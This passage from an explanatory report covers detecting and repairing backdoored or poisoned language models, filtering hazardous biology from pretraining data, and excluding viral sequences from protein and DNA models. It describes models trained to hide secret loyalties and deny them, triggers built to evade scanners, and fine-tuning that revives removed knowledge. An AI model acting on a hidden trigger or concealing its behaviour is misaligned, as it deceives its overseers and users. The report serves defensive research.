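Direct questions worked well on the models without a trigger, but with a 30% false alarm rate. The judge often flagged these models without identifying the problem, and for two of the four, its explanations never mentioned Reagan. On the models with a trigger, direct questions did much better than chance only for Gemma 3, and no explanation mentioned Reagan or Catholicism. The only clean model in the comparison was a Gemma, so the false alarm rates for the other families are unknown.

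Petri could not distinguish poisoned models from clean ones in either group. With the standard instructions, the poisoned models scored between 6.2 and 7.8 on its ten-point scale for behaviour that needs attention, whether or not they had a trigger, and the clean model scored 6.4. When the team instructed Petri to look for backdoors, it gave the clean model a backdoor score of 4.8 and the backdoored models scores between 2.3 and 5.2.

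Other interrogation tools may do better. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to admit to it. An automated investigator did best with tools that used other models to write many varied prompts for the model being audited. Models were easier to audit when they had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents than when they had learned it from examples of the behaviour. The auditing game at Anthropic used synthetic documents, so its teams may have had an easier task than someone investigating poisoned fine-tuning data, which usually consists of example answers.

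### Searching for the trigger

A tester can't simply try every phrase. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than 10²² possible triggers of five tokens. In February 2026, Microsoft researchers published a scanner that narrows the search by getting the model to repeat its own poisoned training samples. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe four steps:

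1. Give the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message, and collect 510 outputs under different settings. Backdoored models often respond with whole poisoned samples, trigger included.
2. Group similar outputs and extract the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. Put each candidate string in front of a few ordinary prompts, score its effect on the model, and keep the ten best candidates.
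4. Flag the model if any of the ten changes its answers by more than a set amount.

The score in the third step is an average over the prompts:

L(x) = average of [γA(x, p) + δH(x, p) + ζD(x, p)],

where x is the candidate, p is a prompt, and γ, δ and ζ are weights. A measures how much attention the model pays to the candidate while it processes the prompt. H measures how unpredictable the output is, with some corrections for useless outputs, and D measures how likely the model's normal answer remains. A real trigger tends to lower all three, because the model processes it almost separately from the prompt and then produces the attacker's response instead of its own.

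The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly. In the smallest model tested, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that substitute words could also set off the backdoors it studied.

The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models. It detected 36 of the 41 that had learned to repeat a fixed phrase and five of the six that had learned to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that sample is too small to establish a low false alarm rate, since the 95% Wilson interval for 0 out of 13 extends to 23%. On the 12 backdoored versions of Llama 3.1 8B, the scanner's detection rate was 83%, compared with 77% for the rival method BAIT and 42% for ICLScan, another rival, which needs to know the hidden behaviour in advance.

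These rates apply only to models with a trigger, so they don't cover a model that always favours the same politician. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that the scanner needs the model's files and works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. An attacker could also train the model to ignore phrases that are close to the trigger but not identical. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes tests on backdoors that require two phrases in different parts of the prompt, which a search for one phrase at a time could easily miss.

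The scanner also depends on the model having memorised its poison, which may be less likely when 250 documents are spread through a pretraining corpus than when they make up much of a fine-tuning dataset. One team found only weak evidence of memorisation even in a model it had backdoored by fine-tuning.

A tester without the model's files can feed the model's outputs back to it as new inputs and wait for the backdoor to appear. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tried this on six models. The method found triggers in 2.16% of iterations, compared with 0.83% when the researchers repeated the same prompt. On clean models, it raised 2 false alarms in 1,185 iterations. If iterations were independent, running 100 would detect about 89% of backdoored models and wrongly flag about 16% of clean ones. But the detection rate varied by model and was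 7% on Qwen-3, while both false alarms came from Llama-3.2.

Detectors can fail completely on backdoors they were not designed for. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tested BEAT, a query-only detector, on backdoors in the layer that converts tokens into numbers. BEAT failed because its assumptions did not match how those backdoors work. For models that also process images, *EntropyScan* (2026) reports a recall of 97.3% on 96 backdoored models and no false alarms on 96 clean ones. The clean set is much larger than Microsoft's, but the test provides little evidence about text-only models.

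### Reading internal activations

A tester with the model's files can also examine its activations, the numbers that represent a prompt inside the model. The simplest tool is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight and sums the results into a score. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment in which probes detected when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, although the examples used to fit the probes included neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. A randomly chosen triggered prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen normal one more than 99% of the time.

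A probe like this can detect a backdoor only when someone uses the trigger, so it is better suited to monitoring a deployed model than to checking one before release. It may also fail on another family of models or on a backdoor that an attacker has trained to evade it, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a method that can work before anyone knows the trigger. The tester takes a public model, assumed to be clean, and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. This copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The tester then runs a large collection of prompts through both models and reads the ones on which the models differ most.

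The team used the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every suspect model. For eight models with backdoors, they scored how well the method ranked the groups, with 1 meaning that the groups most relevant to the backdoor came first. The method scored between 0.40 and 0.91, while random orderings averaged between 0.17 and 0.31. It scored lowest on a model whose trigger was an artificial string, which few ordinary prompts resemble. The researchers deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. The method produces a ranked list for a person to read, and that person still has to decide whether the model has a backdoor.

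### What no test can find

No practical test can find certain backdoors. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this for two situations. In the first, the tester can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. A malicious trainer can modify any model so that it misbehaves only when the input carries a valid digital signature, a code that nobody can produce without a secret key. The tester would have to forge a signature to find an input that triggers the backdoor.

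In the second situation, the tester has the model's full description, including its parameters and training data. The proof covers only certain algorithms that learn from random features, where the trainer generates part of the model at random and fits the rest to the data. A trainer who tampers with only the random numbers can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect. The proof doesn't cover today's large language models, which developers train differently. Both proofs rely on standard cryptographic assumptions, roughly that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time.

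The attacker in both proofs controls the training, whereas someone who contributes poisoned samples has much less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can only label examples according to whether they contain the trigger. If training on m such examples teaches a model to recognise the trigger, a defender with m labelled examples of the same kind can repeat the training and learn to recognise it equally well. A trigger that is too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the model.

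Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the trigger depended on one secret position in the list, the attacker's models recognised it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's with 85% to 93%. When it depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, both sides' models stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing.

This helps the defender, but finding the labelled examples is usually the hard part. Kaneko also tried generating them with an existing trigger-search tool. For triggers made of one or two strings, the defender did as well with these examples as with perfectly labelled ones. When the trigger required ten strings together, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The argument also doesn't apply to a model downloaded from an untrusted developer, who could have changed the parameters directly.

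### After a positive result

Any of these tests can raise a false alarm, so the developer should first confirm the result. If the test produced a candidate trigger, the developer can add it to ordinary prompts and compare how the suspect model and a clean model respond. If the alarm came from an interrogation, the developer can repeat the interrogation on a model trained the same way on trusted data.

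The next step is to find the source of the poison. Microsoft's scanner gets the model to repeat poisoned samples, which the developer can then look up in the dataset with an exact search. The samples' provenance records may show that they share a source. Removing everything from that source is safer than removing only the samples found, as the repair of OLMo 2's preference data suggested.

If the poisoned samples share no phrase, the developer can use comparison training to find their source by elimination. If one of 32 sources is poisoned, training a small model on half the remaining sources in each round would identify it in five rounds. The developer has to keep each source whole, because randomly splitting a dataset with 250 poisoned documents would put about 125 in each half, which may be too few for either model to learn the backdoor.

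The developer also has to retrain or repair the model already trained on the poisoned samples. After poisoned fine-tuning, retraining is usually better, because the run is short and the developer still has the model from before it. Pretraining is much more expensive to repeat, and if the poison was spread evenly, even an early saved copy will have been trained on some of it. But in Anthropic's experiments with 250 poisoned documents, no model showed the backdoor before about 45% of training, so a copy saved well before that point might be safe to resume from once the poison is removed. The developer would have to test this.

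Repair is less reliable. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which several kinds of ordinary safety training failed to remove backdoors, and training on adversarial prompts made them harder to detect. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that targeted latent adversarial training, which works on the model's internal activations, removed backdoors more effectively in the models tested and did not require knowledge of the trigger.

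Another approach is to disable the parts of the model that carry the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features identified the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Disabling certain other features suppressed the switch. A developer who disables the features that respond most strongly to the trigger may therefore leave the backdoor working.

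Conversely, a repaired model can stop misbehaving but still recognise the trigger. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) trained models to announce that they had detected the trigger before carrying out the harmful task, so that detection and harmful behaviour could be measured separately after a repair. An attacker's model would not announce this, but if the trigger is known, a probe of the activations could show whether the model still tells triggered prompts from normal ones. If it does, further fine-tuning might bring the harmful behaviour back, which is a good reason to retrain when the developer can afford it.

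## Filtering hazardous text out of pretraining data

Repairing a backdoored model is unreliable, and removing dangerous scientific knowledge from a trained model is no easier. Developers usually train models to refuse harmful questions instead, but this leaves the knowledge in place, and O'Brien and colleagues consider such safeguards fragile. Filtering out dangerous documents before pretraining should leave an attacker much less to recover.

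*Deep Ignorance*, published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, is one of the most thorough public tests of filtering hazardous text out of pretraining data. The researchers came mainly from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute. They aimed to remove the knowledge measured by WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of biology knowledge that serves as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, instead of writing their own definition. The test's developers had also collected 24,453 papers on dual-use subjects and 66,360 on general biology, which gave the team labelled examples of what to remove and what to keep.

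### A word list followed by a classifier

The first stage is a blocklist of technical terms. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model extract terms from 15,231 of the dual-use papers, then asked it whether each term, taken alone, was relevant to biological risk. They dropped terms that were about as common in general biology as in those papers, which left 6,178. A program then searches every document for these terms. If it finds fewer than two, the document stays in the dataset without further checks, as 91.58% of the pretraining documents did.

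Documents with two or more blocklist terms go to the second stage, a classifier built on ModernBERT-Large, a small language model. The team trained it on 198,184 labelled documents. Nearly all the expert labels were for scientific papers, but a crawl also contains dangerous facts in lectures, news articles and exam questions, so the team had a model rewrite papers in those forms. They also added about 75,000 web pages that the blocklist had flagged and a larger model had labelled. The classifier reads a long document in pieces and flags all of it if any piece scores above a threshold.

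A developer can also skip the classifier and delete everything the blocklist flags, which the team called the strong filter. Their weak filter used only the blocklist on the pretraining data, but both the blocklist and the classifier on the midtraining data, which contains far more science.

The midtraining figures show what the classifier changes. Of every 1,000,000 midtraining documents, the blocklist escalates 93,600. The classifier's threshold determines how many of them return to the dataset:

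| Midtraining filter | Removed | Restored |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist alone (strong) | 93,600 | 0 |
| Two stages, threshold 0.0105 (weak) | 49,600 | 44,000 |
| Two stages, threshold 0.5 | 20,200 | 73,400 |

The influenza article from the university website would probably contain two listed terms, so the strong filter would delete it. Under the two-stage filter, whether it was deleted would depend on the classifier.

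Some of the documents that the classifier restores may be hazardous. Suppose that 5,000 of the million documents are hazardous, that the blocklist escalates 98% of them, and that the classifier then flags 95% of those. The strong filter would remove 4,900 hazardous documents and 88,700 harmless ones. The two-stage filter would remove 4,655 hazardous documents and 44,945 harmless ones. Recall would fall from 98% to about 93%, and the developer would keep another 43,755 harmless documents but let through another 245 hazardous ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a model learns from those 245 documents, which these counts don't measure.

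#### Cost

Filtering takes little computing power compared with training. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that running both stages on all the data took 0.83% as much computation as training one model, and that the weak filter took 0.61%. About half of the 0.83% went into rewriting papers as training examples for the classifier, which a developer has to do only once.

Filtering's share was larger when measured in processor time. It used 80 processors for about a day and a half, or about 2,900 processor-hours, while training one model took about 15,600. That is still modest, especially since one filtered dataset can be used to train many models.

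#### What the filter gets wrong

On a test set of the expert-labelled papers and their rewritten versions, the blocklist had a recall of 98% and a precision of 58%. These scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 53% of the harmless documents, most of them papers on general biology. It flagged only 8.42% of documents across the whole pretraining dataset, but this overall rate doesn't show how often it flags harmless documents in neighbouring subjects.

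The 98% recall was measured on papers from the same collection as those that supplied the terms, so it is weak evidence that the filter would catch other kinds of text, such as a forum post that describes the same ideas in plain words. The team did not measure recall on the real training data because labelling enough of it would have been too much work. They inferred that recall was high from how little hazardous knowledge the filtered models had.

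The classifier also made odd mistakes. O'Brien and colleagues printed a few randomly chosen documents that the two-stage filter had removed, including an article about a basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19, a news report on oil prices, and a programmer's question about protecting software from copying. Most of the removed documents from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, were probably harmless.

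The low threshold helps explain this. The filter removed a document if the classifier scored any part of it above 0.0105, or slightly more than 1%. The team chose this value with little tuning, and it removed about 5% of the midtraining documents. They expect better classifiers to make fewer mistakes. The classifier was also trained only on English examples, so its recall in other languages is unknown.

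The team published their code and models but withheld the documents they removed. Like the links that LAION removed, filtered-out documents could lead someone to the harmful material, so a developer needs to store them securely or delete them.

### What the filtered models knew

To measure the effect of filtering, the team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on either filtered or unfiltered data, using 550 billion tokens for each model. They repeated a little of the filtered data to reach that total, so that any gap in knowledge would not be due to training on fewer tokens.

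WMDP-Bio offers four answers per question, so random guessing should score 25%, but the team found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. Three other language models could all pick the right answer to 405 of the questions without seeing the question. The team therefore used two stricter versions. One keeps only the other 868 questions. The other hides the options from the model and checks which of the four answers it assigns the highest probability as a continuation, after adjusting for length.

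The table shows the results as percentages, including results for two more combinations of filters. The general score is an average over four standard tests of knowledge, common sense and reading.

| Pretraining filter | Midtraining filter | WMDP-Bio, options shown | WMDP-Bio, options hidden | General score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Blocklist | Blocklist (strong) | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
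| Blocklist | Two stages (weak) | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| Two stages | Two stages | 35.3 | 25.7 | 57.4 |
| Two stages | Blocklist | 36.8 | 25.2 | 56.2 |

Every filtered model scored close to chance when the options were hidden, but kept about half or slightly more of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing when they were shown. Some of this may be skill at multiple-choice tests that the stricter version did not eliminate. The team also checked whether filtering had made the models less familiar with such tests. They trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on nearly 100,000 multiple-choice documents, and both gained about two points, so unfamiliarity with the format did not explain the gap between them.

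The four filtered models' scores are too close to rank. On 868 questions, a score of 35% has a margin of error of about three points, and the team trained only one model for each combination. The similar scores still favor the two-stage filter, which restored 4.4% of midtraining documents with no measurable loss of protection. This suggests that most of the extra documents the strong filter removed were harmless.

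The general scores show no clear damage from filtering. Most of the gap between 55.5 and 57.9 comes from a single test, predicting the last word of a passage, and may be due to chance. The team also tested high-school and college biology separately and described the effects of filtering on general abilities as minor. However, they left virology and medical genetics questions out of that biology test because these overlap too much with WMDP-Bio. If a model had lost its knowledge of ordinary virology, the filtering would therefore look successful on WMDP-Bio, and the biology score would not show the loss. To find out what vaccine researchers would lose, a developer needs a test of harmless virology, written by people who can distinguish it from hazardous virology.

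### Resistance to fine-tuning

The main test was whether an attacker could teach a filtered model what it had missed. The team fine-tuned each model on two passes through the 24,453 dual-use papers, which took 10,000 parameter updates and about 300 million tokens.

They compared filtering with circuit breaking, a safeguard that developers add after training. It trains a small set of extra parameters to scramble the model's internal activations on harmful text while leaving those on other text alone. A second version added latent adversarial training, in which the developer disturbs the activations to provoke the unwanted behaviour and trains the model to resist it.

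Before any tampering, filtering and circuit breaking did about equally well, with circuit breaking slightly ahead when the model could see the answer options and filtering slightly ahead otherwise. Filtering held up better against fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues report that their filtered models resisted the attack for all 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as safeguards added after training had lasted.

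Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly disabled circuit breaking, but it did not change the filtered models' WMDP-Bio scores. A company that adapts an open-weight model to its own documents could therefore remove a safeguard like circuit breaking by accident, though it can't restore knowledge that filtering kept out of the model that way.

Filtering did worse against an attack that directly manipulates the model's activations. The attack raised the filtered models' scores when the answer options were visible but not when they were hidden, and the team suspects that it taught the models to guess better. Combining filtering with circuit breaking gave the best results overall, but no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it a relevant passage.

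The team also tried to replace the missing knowledge with false knowledge. They had a language model rewrite the dual-use papers with wrong facts and added the results to the midtraining data, in effect poisoning their own dataset. This slowed relearning slightly on one test. On the others it raised the models' scores more often than it lowered them, perhaps because even false text about biology teaches a model the vocabulary. They concluded that false facts are hard to implant at this scale, at least when the documents are written separately and don't share a consistent false account.

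#### Whether 10,000 steps is enough

The researchers doubt that their result would stop a determined attacker, because 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens are not much in absolute terms. The tokens amount to about 0.05% of the text that the models had trained on, and one run took about 17 hours on two processors. Anyone who can fine-tune a model for 100 steps has the equipment and skill to continue for thousands more at little extra cost.

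The researchers place more hope in the difficulty of finding good training material. WMDP reports spending more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and truly dangerous documents should be harder to assemble than harmless substitutes. This argument is reasonable for a lone amateur but weaker for a well-funded group with its own scientists, although such a group may also need the model less. The researchers acknowledge that nobody understands well how the effort spent on such a dataset relates to what a model learns from it.

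The experiment was also limited to small, text-only models that had not been trained to follow instructions. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model reached about 50% on the full WMDP-Bio test, whereas other open models of similar size scored between 61% and 72%. Testing known attacks cannot rule out that a better one would succeed.

Filtering works better on some kinds of harm than others. Two other groups removed toxic and other harmful text from pretraining data and found that some attacks then worked better on the resulting models. O'Brien and colleagues tested a 1.7-billion-parameter model from one of these groups. Filtering made it only slightly harder to undo the model's safety training by fine-tuning, and left the model much more vulnerable to prompts containing many examples of bad answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because dangerous science consists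 of precise facts found in a small share of documents, while rudeness or a willingness to help criminals requires no particular facts. If so, a filtered model still needs safety training, and developers should not expect filtering to prevent behaviour that a model can learn from many kinds of text.

### Anthropic's filtering study

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker et al., 2025) describes a similar experiment at Anthropic, which aimed to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers first compared six ways of detecting this information. The method that needed the least compute measured how densely the names of hazardous things occurred in a document. A more unusual method was to train a "canary" model on harmful documents and flag any document that it predicted much better than an ordinary model did.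 The two most accurate methods used a language model to assess each document against written rules about harmful content. One used Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the rules in its prompt, and the other used a much smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples.

The team had no labelled documents, so they had Claude write harmful and harmless ones and scored the detectors on those. Their measure was the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

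F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.96 and the small classifier 0.94. Running Sonnet over the whole corpus would have cost too much, so the team tried the small classifier alone and with other detectors.

Adding the more accurate detector made the filter worse. When Sonnet reviewed what the small classifier had flagged, the model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on the harmful test than a model trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suggest that real web documents differ from the ones Claude had written, and that harmful content is hard to define in a prompt. Measuring recall with model-written samples alone can therefore mislead a red team, because two detectors that differ by 0.02 on those samples can differ far more, and in the opposite direction, on real documents.

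The small classifier worked better alone. At the threshold the team chose, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing scores 25%, so the share of the model's knowledge that survived was roughly

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.67,

which gives the 33% reduction that Anthropic reports. By the same formula, the weak filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed about 50% with the options shown and 84% with them hidden. The comparison is only rough, because the studies used different models, questions and targets. Anthropic's unfiltered model was also less than nine points above chance, which left little room to measure a reduction.

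O'Brien's team preferred removing too much text to missing hazardous material. Chen's team instead looked for a threshold that removed some harmful knowledge without a significant loss in chemistry, biology, code or prose, and accepted that most of the harmful knowledge they measured would remain. They found that stricter thresholds harmed performance in chemistry and biology first, while the effect on mathematics varied between thresholds with no clear pattern.

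The cautious choice makes sense for a company that can still block dangerous answers, but it would be harder to defend for an open-weight model. Chen and colleagues left open whether fine-tuning could restore what their filter removed. They also did not report what share of the documents it removed, so readers can't compare its data loss with that of the *Deep Ignorance* filters.

### Filtering parts of a document

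Both studies kept or removed whole documents. When a long textbook chapter contains one hazardous paragraph, this means either losing the harmless text or keeping the hazardous paragraph. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. A developer can delete the flagged tokens, or keep them as context without training the model to predict them.

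One study tested filtering by removing medical text, a harmless stand-in for dangerous material. Filtering individual tokens reduced the models' medical ability as much as filtering whole documents, with less harm to the abilities the researchers wanted to keep. The study labelled the tokens using sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activations into simpler features, and then trained a classifier to reproduce the labels with little compute. Labelling errors mattered less when the models had enough pretraining compute.

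Filtering had a greater effect on larger models, across sizes spanning two orders of magnitude. For the largest, Rathi and Radford report a 7,000-fold slowdown in medicine, meaning that the filtered model was roughly as good at medicine as an unfiltered one trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing power. This is encouraging because larger models generally learn more from each example, so they might have been expected to learn more from whatever a filter missed. But the figure compares filtered with unfiltered training, so it doesn't show how much a very large filtered model would still know.

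Medicine may also be easier to filter than hazardous biology. It is a broad subject with its own vocabulary, and the experiment counted all of it as unwanted. A biosecurity filter has to remove a narrow part of virology and keep the rest, though the two often appear in the same paragraph and use the same words. Token filtering lets a developer remove text more precisely, but someone still has to decide which sentences are hazardous.

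Models trained on filtered data could still learn to behave well when users asked about medicine. This matters because a developer might worry that filtering would leave a model unable to recognise a dangerous subject, when it should decline to answer or admit its ignorance.

### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Another group of methods keeps the hazardous documents in training but tries to store what they teach in a part of the model that the developer can later delete. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced one such method. Normally, each training token changes parameters throughout the model. In one experiment, the researchers restricted the updates from 20 virology-related tokens to a small designated region of a model with 0.7 billion parameters, then removed that region after training.

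The researchers then retrained the reduced model on some virology text to see whether the knowledge would come back. Its loss (the logarithm of perplexity) was still 0.182 higher than before the removal on the WMDP-Bio papers, and 0.032 higher on ordinary educational web text. This means its perplexity was about 20% higher on the dual-use papers and about 3% higher on the web text. Twenty tokens can't cover all of virology, so the region must also have absorbed knowledge that nobody had labelled.

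This absorption is the main attraction of the approach. Developers who filter out whole documents must either leave in some of the knowledge they want to remove or lose other knowledge along with it, and absorption might solve this problem. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) illustrates the problem with two such filters meant to remove biology. The weak one drops only articles classified as biology, so it misses the biology in articles on medicine or chemistry. The strict one also drops articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and the earth and environment, so all the other knowledge in those articles is lost.

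The paper's method, Selective Gradient Masking, assigns a dedicated set of parameters to the unwanted subject. Training on documents labelled as part of that subject updates only those parameters. When the model is trained on an unlabelled document about the same subject, most of the learning also goes to the dedicated parameters, probably because they already hold related knowledge. The developer can therefore label only the clear cases, accepting low recall, and keep the doubtful documents in the training data. Deleting the dedicated parameters still removes much of what the model learned from those documents. According to the paper, two earlier methods of this kind, including gradient routing, removed unwanted knowledge better than data filtering when some labels were wrong.

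The drawback is that the developer has to plan for this before pretraining begins. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tries to remove hazardous knowledge afterwards, using mixture-of-experts models. Such a model contains many groups of parameters, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. The method, REX, adds new experts to a pretrained model, moves the hazardous knowledge into them and then removes them.

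Moving knowledge from a model's original experts into removable ones was harder than directing it there from the start. With only the masking rule from the earlier method, the model still scored 68.4% on WMDP after losing its extra experts, because the rule keeps new knowledge out of the original experts but does not remove what they already hold. REX therefore adds two mechanisms, one that makes the original experts forget and one that sends hazardous text to the new ones. Even then, cutting out the new experts left between 30.5 and 36.6 points of WMDP-Bio score in the rest of the model, and removing those points required a separate cleanup step. Because that step alters a finished model, as other fragile safeguards do, a developer would need to test it with long fine-tuning attacks like those in *Deep Ignorance* before releasing the parameters.

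A removable part has one practical advantage over a filter: the same training run yields both a complete model, which a developer could offer to approved biologists, and a reduced one for everyone else. With filtering, the developer would have to train two models. But anyone who steals the complete model gets everything that the reduced one lacks.

### What developers disclose

Several large developers have said that they filter pretraining data for harmful content. O'Brien and colleagues list documents from Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, all published in 2025, but add that none gives precise details of what the developer removed, how, how much, or how it judged success. An outsider would need these details to estimate a filter's recall or how much useful science it excludes.

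OpenAI has been among the more specific developers in describing its filtering. According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), the model card for the company's open-weight model says that OpenAI filtered pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". This statement doesn't show how well the filter worked. There were also hints that OpenAI had filtered the data for GPT-4o, an earlier model that it does not release for download.

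Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that companies "could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it". She attributed their silence to competition and to worries about copyright, since a company that describes its filters reveals something about what it collected. Biosecurity is a better reason to keep the blocklist and the removed documents secret, but it doesn't justify withholding test results or the share of documents removed.

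Chen and colleagues explain Anthropic's classifiers and results at length but do not identify any released Claude model that was trained on the filtered data. All these company statements are at least a year old, and the companies have since released several new generations of models, so a model card from 2025 is poor evidence of how a company selected the data for a model released in late 2026.

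Outsiders can test an open-weight model, but they learn little about its filter from the result. O'Brien and colleagues ran their stricter multiple-choice version of WMDP-Bio on Gemma 3 4B, a Google model whose technical report mentions filtering. It scored 52.4%, while their own unfiltered model scored 43.2%. The gap doesn't prove that Google's filter failed, because Gemma trained on far more data and the filter may have targeted other kinds of harm. To measure the filter's effect, outsiders would need a second Gemma trained on unfiltered data.

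A developer could provide that comparison at moderate cost by training two small models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, and letting an independent group test both. The group could also report the filter's recall on planted samples without publishing the blocklist or the removed documents.

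## Deciding which biological data to withhold

The filters in *Deep Ignorance* began with a list of technical terms, which works because scientists who write about dangerous biology have to name it. The same list would find almost nothing in the training data of a biological foundation model, which consists of biological sequences or structures instead of ordinary text. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and biologists write it as a string of letters, using one letter for each of about 20 kinds of amino acid. They write DNA as a string in a four-letter alphabet. To a human reader, the string for a dangerous protein looks much like the string for a harmless one.

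The models learn from these strings roughly as language models learn from prose. ESM-2, a widely used family of protein models, learns by filling in hidden letters. Evo 2, a DNA model from the non-profit Arc Institute, learns by predicting the next letter. Evolution tends to eliminate mutations that stop a protein from working, so a model that learns which letters are likely in which places also learns which mutations would probably do damage, without being told what any protein does.

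Other datasets record experimental measurements. Each row might give the sequence of one protein variant and a number for how well that variant works. The hazard comes from the link between the sequences and the numbers, which a keyword search cannot detect because it could at most match a column heading.

Developers therefore search by label and by resemblance. Hayes, Rao and colleagues (2025), in the *ESM3 supplement*, describe how they did this for ESM3-open, the open-weight version of a protein model called ESM3:

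1. They collected about 4 million sequences that a public database labels as viral and that resemble almost nothing except other viral sequences.
2. They made a second list from the organisms on the US government's register of tightly regulated pathogens and toxins. It contained 147,000 non-viral sequences and 40,000 more viral ones.
3. They compared the training data with both lists and removed every sequence above a set degree of similarity, 10.6 million in all.

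The comparison uses alignment, in which a program lines up two strings and counts the matching letters. Alignment finds close relatives of a listed protein even if nobody has labelled them, but it can miss a protein that has the same function and a very different sequence. ESM3 also accepts keywords that describe a protein's function, so the team deleted 9,462 of the 68,103 keywords because they were tied to viruses and toxins. They kept any keyword that harmless proteins share, unless it contained one of their filter terms.

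Developers might be able to use a model's internal representations to find some of the viral proteins that sequence alignment misses. *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that ESM3-open's representations separate viral proteins from cellular ones, even though the model was trained without viral sequences. In preliminary tests on two other kinds of protein model, a simple classifier using the models' representations scored a random viral protein above a random cellular one more than 98% of the time. However, the classifier does not distinguish viruses that threaten people from the many that infect only bacteria.

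### What exclusion did to the models

The usual test of such a model is whether it can predict the effect of mutations. Experimenters change a protein in many ways and measure how well each variant works, then the model ranks the same variants without having seen the measurements. The Spearman correlation compares the two rankings. If n variants have no ties, and d is the difference between a variant's two ranks, then

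ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

A perfect match gives 1, and unrelated rankings average 0. If the laboratory ranks five variants 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the model ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, then Σd² is 4 and ρ is 0.8.

Hayes and colleagues trained a second model with the same computing power but no exclusions, to measure how much the exclusions reduced performance. They tested both models on 28 sets of experiments on viral proteins and 189 on other proteins. They also scored, from 0 to 1, how accurately each model predicted the three-dimensional structure of viral proteins.

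| Task | Without exclusions | ESM3-open |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of mutations, viral proteins | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Effect of mutations, other proteins | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Structure of viral proteins | 0.60 | 0.56 |

A score of 0.17 is no better than that of a simple table of how often one amino acid replaces another in nature. The researchers conclude that ESM3-open contains essentially no information about how these viral proteins evolved. Its ability to predict their structures hardly changed, perhaps because the same physical rules govern how all proteins fold. Even the unfiltered model did worse on viral proteins than an older statistical method, so the exclusions removed an ability that was already weak.

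Evo 2's developers left the genomes of all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, out of its training data, but kept viruses that infect bacteria. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report in a February 2025 preprint, *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, that the model had high perplexity on the excluded genomes. Its predictions did not correlate with the measured effects of mutations in proteins from human viruses. When the team tried to make it produce such proteins, it did about as well as chance. It was competitive with the best models of its kind on bacterial and human proteins.

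These results are weaker evidence than those for ESM3-open, because the team compared Evo 2's performance across different kinds of sequences instead of comparing Evo 2 with an unfiltered version. Some of the weakness on human viruses might have remained even if the model had trained on them, since these viruses evolve quickly and protein models often perform poorly on them.

#### How much to exclude

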